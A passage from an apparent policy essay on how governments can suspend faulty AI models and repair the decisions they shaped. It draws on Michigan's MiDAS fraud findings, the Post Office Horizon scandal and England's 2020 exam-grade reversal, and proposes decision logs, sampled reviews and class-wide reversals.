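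As a remedy, the coalition sensibly asked GSA to negotiate government terms with the leading developers itself and publish a list of those that accept, from which small agencies could choose. State and local governments can already buy technology through GSA's main catalogue of contracts, so some might benefit too. Without such a list, GSA's clause binds the company that signs the contract, and that company may be unable to make the developer comply. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reported that some commenters on earlier drafts were relieved by the final clause but still worried about how it would work in practice.

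A small agency can also pay monthly or by use, keep its own copies of prompts and logs, and cancel the model's permission to change agency records, all without having to bargain. The objection about bargaining power is strongest for early notice of faults and for records held by the developer, where a small customer has to rely on whatever other customers get.

### Could officials abuse the right to stop?

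An official could also use a right to suspend a model at any time, without giving a reason, to punish its developer. The history of GSA's clause makes this a practical concern. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* points out that GSA released its first public draft after the government's break with Anthropic. A federal court in California later found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. The final clause also lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing. Under the June draft, the government didn't have to show suppliers the tests.

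A contract term doesn't make retaliation lawful. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their contracts because of what they have said. But the supplier has to prove the motive in court, which is harder when the government never had to give a reason. A supplier that fears suspension may also adjust its model to please officials, and users could not easily tell.

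The agency can let the duty manager disable a model immediately, without first justifying the stop to the supplier. Requiring proof beforehand would reduce the risk of abuse, but it would also leave people exposed to a faulty model while officials assembled a case. The stop is temporary and lapses after, say, ten working days unless by then the agency has given the supplier written reasons and evidence, and an official outside the chain of command that ordered the stop has confirmed it. If the evidence is classified, that official needs a clearance, and the supplier may get only a summary.

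This would make it harder to disguise an ordinary dispute as an emergency, without slowing down the duty manager. It wouldn't have prevented the order against Anthropic, which came from the President and went far beyond any one contract.

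## Repairing decisions the model has already shaped

Once the benefits agency goes back to a version of its model that can read payslips, it decides new claims correctly again. But the 600 people the faulty version wrongly refused still haven't been paid, and they still have letters telling them they don't qualify.

Repair means finding and correcting the decisions that a fault made wrong, and undoing their effects as far as possible. Rollback can't do this, because it changes only what the model writes from then on. By then the agency has already sent letters and stopped payments. If a decision created a debt, the tax office may have taken the person's refund to pay it. Someone has to reverse each of these effects separately. Some effects, such as an eviction, may be impossible to reverse, and then the agency can only pay compensation.

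### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to find fraud by comparing claimants' reports with records from employers and other agencies. If MiDAS had only a person's total pay for a quarter, it spread the total evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. Someone who had lost a job partway through the quarter could therefore appear to be hiding earnings.

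Lawson's 2018 ruling in *Cahoo v. Sas Inst. Inc*, a lawsuit over the system, gives the claimants' account of what happened next. MiDAS sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire that didn't explain what was in dispute. It went to an online account that many people no longer checked, because MiDAS was examining claims up to six years old. Anyone who chose certain answers, or didn't reply within ten days, was found to have committed intentional fraud. The state then demanded repayment with penalties and interest, regularly between $10,000 and $50,000, and could take wages and tax refunds to collect it.

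MiDAS made these findings without a human check from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology. The agency's first partial review covered 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes the full review. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of another 22,589 that the computer had started and then passed to an investigator.

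People whose fraud findings were reversed could still owe money. The agency reported that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The reversals still mattered, because a fraud finding could add thousands of dollars in penalties.

The cases from this period involved 49,910 people. The agency has since acknowledged wrongly accusing about 40,000, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

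#### How long repair took

Stopping the automated findings did little for people who had already received one, as Grant Bauserman's case shows. In December 2014 the agency told him that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It declared the finding void on 30 September, nearly eight weeks after it turned off the automation and three weeks after he sued. It later returned his money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

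For other people, the agency finished its review in August 2017 and was then refunding more than $20.8 million. The refunds restored lost benefits, but many people spent them on legal fees from fighting the accusations, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Some losses were far larger than any refund. In the lawsuit Lawson described, one woman said the false finding had led to her eviction, and another said it had driven her into bankruptcy.

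In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages as well as refunds. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves, so about 3,200 people stood to receive a share, Bridge Michigan reported. Their payments were due more than eight years after the automated findings stopped.

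### Horizon and the missing evidence

Michigan's agency eventually reviewed its records and admitted the errors, but Britain's state-owned Post Office spent years denying that its accounting system, Horizon, was at fault. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches, and from 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, which Fujitsu had built. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make up these shortfalls and prosecuted many of them.

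A subpostmaster could see the branch's figures, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the detailed records and error logs that might have shown why the figures were wrong. The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, so accused subpostmasters needed evidence controlled by the organisation accusing them. In 2019, in a case brought by 555 subpostmasters, the High Court found that errors in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely.

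The first volume of the official inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, concluded that the Post Office's leaders should have realised that the system made errors but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted, and the inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves as a result, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

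By October 2026, almost seven years after the High Court's ruling, the Post Office compensation schemes had paid more than £1.7 billion and settled 87% of claims, and people who had been wrongly prosecuted had until the following summer to apply (Lloyd, 2026, *Post Office scandal*).

Humboldt County, California, corrected a much smaller error quickly because it had evidence outside the faulty system. In 2008, the county's vote-counting software deleted 197 ballots and kept no trace of them in its log. *The Reversal Gap* (Zinner, 2026) reports that volunteers found the error by scanning the paper ballots again. An AI system's log is more useful if someone who doesn't have to defend the system, such as an agency's internal auditors, holds a copy. Claimants should also be able to get the record of their own case.

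### What to record for each decision

The log that an agency keeps for testing substitute models can also help with repair. For each decision, it should give the model and its exact version, the input, the output, what the official did and the date. Suppose the benefits agency keeps such a log and learns that an update ten working days ago made the model misread a new payslip format. Each entry narrows the search:

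| Entry in the log | How the agency uses it | Claims left to check |
|---|---|---|
| No log | Starts with a year of decisions | 2,200,000 |
| Date | Keeps the ten days since the update | 100,000 |
| Model and version | Leaves out claims that staff prepared themselves | 60,000 |
| Output | Keeps only draft refusals | 12,000 |
| Input | Keeps only claims with the new payslip | 1,500 |
| Official's action | Leaves out drafts that a caseworker corrected | 1,400 |

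A caseworker usually rechecks 20 drafts a day, so rechecking all 60,000 drafts from the faulty version would take 3,000 staff-days. The last 1,400 would take 70 staff-days, or seven working days for ten caseworkers.

The log has to be fairly detailed for this to work. It should record the model version as well as the date, because a supplier may introduce an update gradually and send some requests to the old version for several days. The logged input should include the claimant's documents and the instructions and rulebook passages that the model received. The logged output should be the whole draft with its reasons, because a correct refusal can still rest on a wrong fact that affects the person's next claim.

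Narrowing the search this far is safe only if the agency has understood the fault. If the model also misreads some older payslips, the filter will miss the people who sent them. The agency can test for this by rechecking 600 of the other 10,500 draft refusals. If it finds no more errors of this kind, it can be about 95% confident that it has missed fewer than about 50 people. The test takes 30 staff-days, which is a lot compared with the 70 for the review, but without it the agency would be guessing about the cause.

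By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had overturned 6,872 of the fraud findings that investigators had handled, and it had originally averaged wages over a quarter in 72% of the overturned findings (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). If the agency had logged which findings were based on averaged wages, reviewers could have started with those cases.

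It also helps to record where each decision went next, such as the payments system, the tax office or a debt collector. In 2021 a Michigan woman told Bridge Michigan that the agency had cleared her of fraud but was still taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks for an old debt. Being cleared of fraud doesn't always cancel a debt, so she may still have owed money for an honest overpayment. But if the debt came from the fraud finding, the agency had corrected the decision without stopping the resulting deductions.

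### Reviewing each case

Reviewing each case individually is meant to clear the people the system wrongly accused and keep the findings that were sound. It is also the only usual remedy that can establish what each person lost.

The agency has to start the review itself, because many people never appeal. In Michigan, appeals had resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period. The later review reversed about 44,000 cases that nobody had appealed. Some people probably didn't know about the finding, and others may have been unable to face a hearing or pay a lawyer.

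The main objection to review is delay. Michigan didn't finish its review until two years after the automated findings stopped. People with the strongest cases had to wait too, because a reviewer can't know which cases are strong before opening them. Reviewing claims also costs money that doesn't reach the victims. By the end of June 2026, the British government had paid £126.1 million in legal costs to run the Horizon schemes (*Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026*, 2026).

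Individual claims can draw people into another dispute with the institution that harmed them. The Horizon inquiry criticised the Post Office and the government for an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" to compensation. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, argues that the Post Office's own approach was more to blame than its lawyers. If so, using a different reviewer could remove part of the objection to individual claims, but thousands of files would still take just as long to read.

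### Reversing a whole class

A government can instead reverse every decision of a certain kind at once, as England did with school exam grades in August 2020. A statistical model had lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Four days after publishing the results, the government replaced each grade with the teacher's unless the model's was higher. Zinner notes that this was possible because every school had already submitted its assessments. The appeals process couldn't have handled hundreds of thousands of results before universities filled their places.

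The price of this speed is that some sound decisions are reversed too. In England, the teachers had been generous, and more so in some subjects than in others. For MiDAS, the review's results make it possible to estimate what would have happened if Michigan had cancelled every unappealed finding on the day it stopped:

| Who made the finding | Wrong findings cancelled | Sound findings cancelled |
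|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 34,200 | 6,000 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 9,900 | 12,700 |

This would have been worthwhile for the computer's own findings. It would have cleared almost six people for every sound finding lost, two years sooner than most of them were cleared. Michigan could also have cancelled only the fraud findings and their penalties, and left any honest overpayments for later review. Someone who had cheated would then have escaped the penalty but might still have had to repay the benefits.

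The choice for the second group depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. If leaving a wrong decision in place does harm $H$ and cancelling a sound one does harm $L$, reversing the class is better than leaving it alone when the share of wrong decisions is above

$$\frac{L}{H+L}$$

If a false accusation is twice as harmful as a lost penalty, cancelling all the findings does less harm than keeping them when more than a third are wrong, and here 44% were. But Michigan could have suspended collection for this group while it reviewed the findings, which would have prevented much of the harm without giving up the 12,700 sound ones.

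An agency can estimate the error rate from a random sample before it finishes a review. If 85% of findings are wrong, a sample of 400 will usually give an estimate within about four percentage points of that. The agency can then decide within weeks what to do with each group.

Britain used this remedy for Horizon convictions in 2024, when Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of them. Ministers accepted the risk of clearing some people who had really stolen. Anyone outside the chosen class still has to wait. The law didn't cover about 100 prosecutions of subpostmasters by the benefits department, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that a review of those was still moving slowly in July 2026.

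Compensation can be standardised in a similar way. By 31 July 2026 the largest Horizon scheme had paid about £704 million in fixed sums to more than 9,300 people, or roughly £75,000 each, according to the British government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). A fixed sum overpays some people and underpays others, and someone who has waited for years may accept too little just to be finished. Offering a fixed sum alongside a full assessment, as this scheme does, seems a reasonable compromise.

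### Suspending enforcement

Suspending enforcement means leaving the decisions in place but collecting no money and imposing no further penalties until someone has checked them. This is the easiest of these remedies to defend on weak evidence, because the agency can do it on the first day, before it knows how many decisions are wrong, and can later resume collecting from people who do owe money. In an earlier federal case over MiDAS, Michigan agreed to suspend all collection under the automated system, according to Lawson.

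The objection to suspending debt collection is that people remain accused and the agency loses much of its reason to hurry. A fraud finding can block a new claim even when nobody is collecting the debt, so a suspension should also cover those consequences and interest. Suspension also doesn't return money the agency has already taken.

In a later Michigan dispute, a pause on debt collection lasted nearly three years. In 2022 a court stopped the state from collecting certain benefit overpayments from people who had appealed in time. The pause ended in May 2025, when the court approved a $55 million settlement affecting more than 23,000 workers, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025). The pause protected people who owed nothing, but others learned only when it ended that they might still have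 to pay. Requiring the agency to cancel any debt it has not reviewed by a deadline would prevent such long waits, though some people would escape debts they owed.

Suspension does little for someone whose claim the agency has refused, because the agency isn't collecting anything from them. At the benefits agency, reviewing the 1,400 refusals within seven days is clearly the best choice. Approving all 1,400 claims would pay 800 people who don't qualify and save only a short delay. If the agency had no log of inputs and had to search all 12,000 draft refusals, the same ten caseworkers would need 60 working days. Provisional payments would then make much more sense, at least for people who say they can't pay for food or rent.

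### When the model only advised

A log entry stating that a person reviewed a decision is weak evidence that the decision was right. The log may show that a caseworker signed a draft 15 minutes after opening it, but not whether they read the evidence. Michigan's investigators had handled 22,589 of the fraud findings, and the agency still reversed 44% of them. That is about half the error rate of the computer alone, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

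For many claims, a reviewer doesn't need to know whether the model or the caseworker caused a refusal. If the payslip shows that someone qualifies, the refusal is wrong either way. Decisions that leave room for judgement, such as whether to waive a debt because of hardship, are harder to review. Two careful officials could reasonably disagree, so a reviewer can't identify a bad decision just by checking the answer.

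An agency can estimate how much its staff rely on the model by having some of them decide similar cases without the model's advice. Suppose staff refuse 25% of hardship requests when they see the model's recommendation and 10% when they don't. The recommendations then probably account for about 15 of every 25 refusals. The agency doesn't know which 15, so the fair remedy is to offer all 25 people a new decision by an official who hasn't seen the model's advice.

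Sometimes there is no record that a model was involved. A caseworker might paste a medical report into a general chatbot, read the summary and write the decision themselves. If the summary left out a diagnosis, the agency could not find the affected claims by searching for the model's name. The agency can reduce this problem by building a tool into the claims application to summarise documents and save each summary to the file, but staff may still use other tools they prefer.

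### How long to keep the log

A good decision log is also a privacy risk. It contains payslips, medical evidence and the model's inferences about people, and if auditors hold a copy, attackers have another place to steal them from. European data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary. But deleting the log early can make repair impossible. Michigan finished its review almost four years after MiDAS made its first findings. A log kept for only six months, the minimum the EU's AI Act will set for deployers, would have been gone by then.

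The agency can keep different parts of the log for different periods. A short entry with the claim number, model version, type of output, official's action and date reveals relatively little and takes up almost no space, so the agency can keep it for many years. The claimant's documents can stay in the ordinary case file, and the log can refer to them instead of including copies. The full draft is more sensitive, but the agency should probably keep it for at least as long as someone can appeal the decision or the state can still collect a debt based on it. When a fault comes to light, the agency has to stop routine deletion at once, as it does after tampering.

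Caseworkers have a privacy interest too. A record of how long each person spent on each draft would help investigators, but managers could also use it to push staff to sign faster, which would make the next fault harder to catch. The agency could show these times only to auditors and bar managers from using them in performance reviews.
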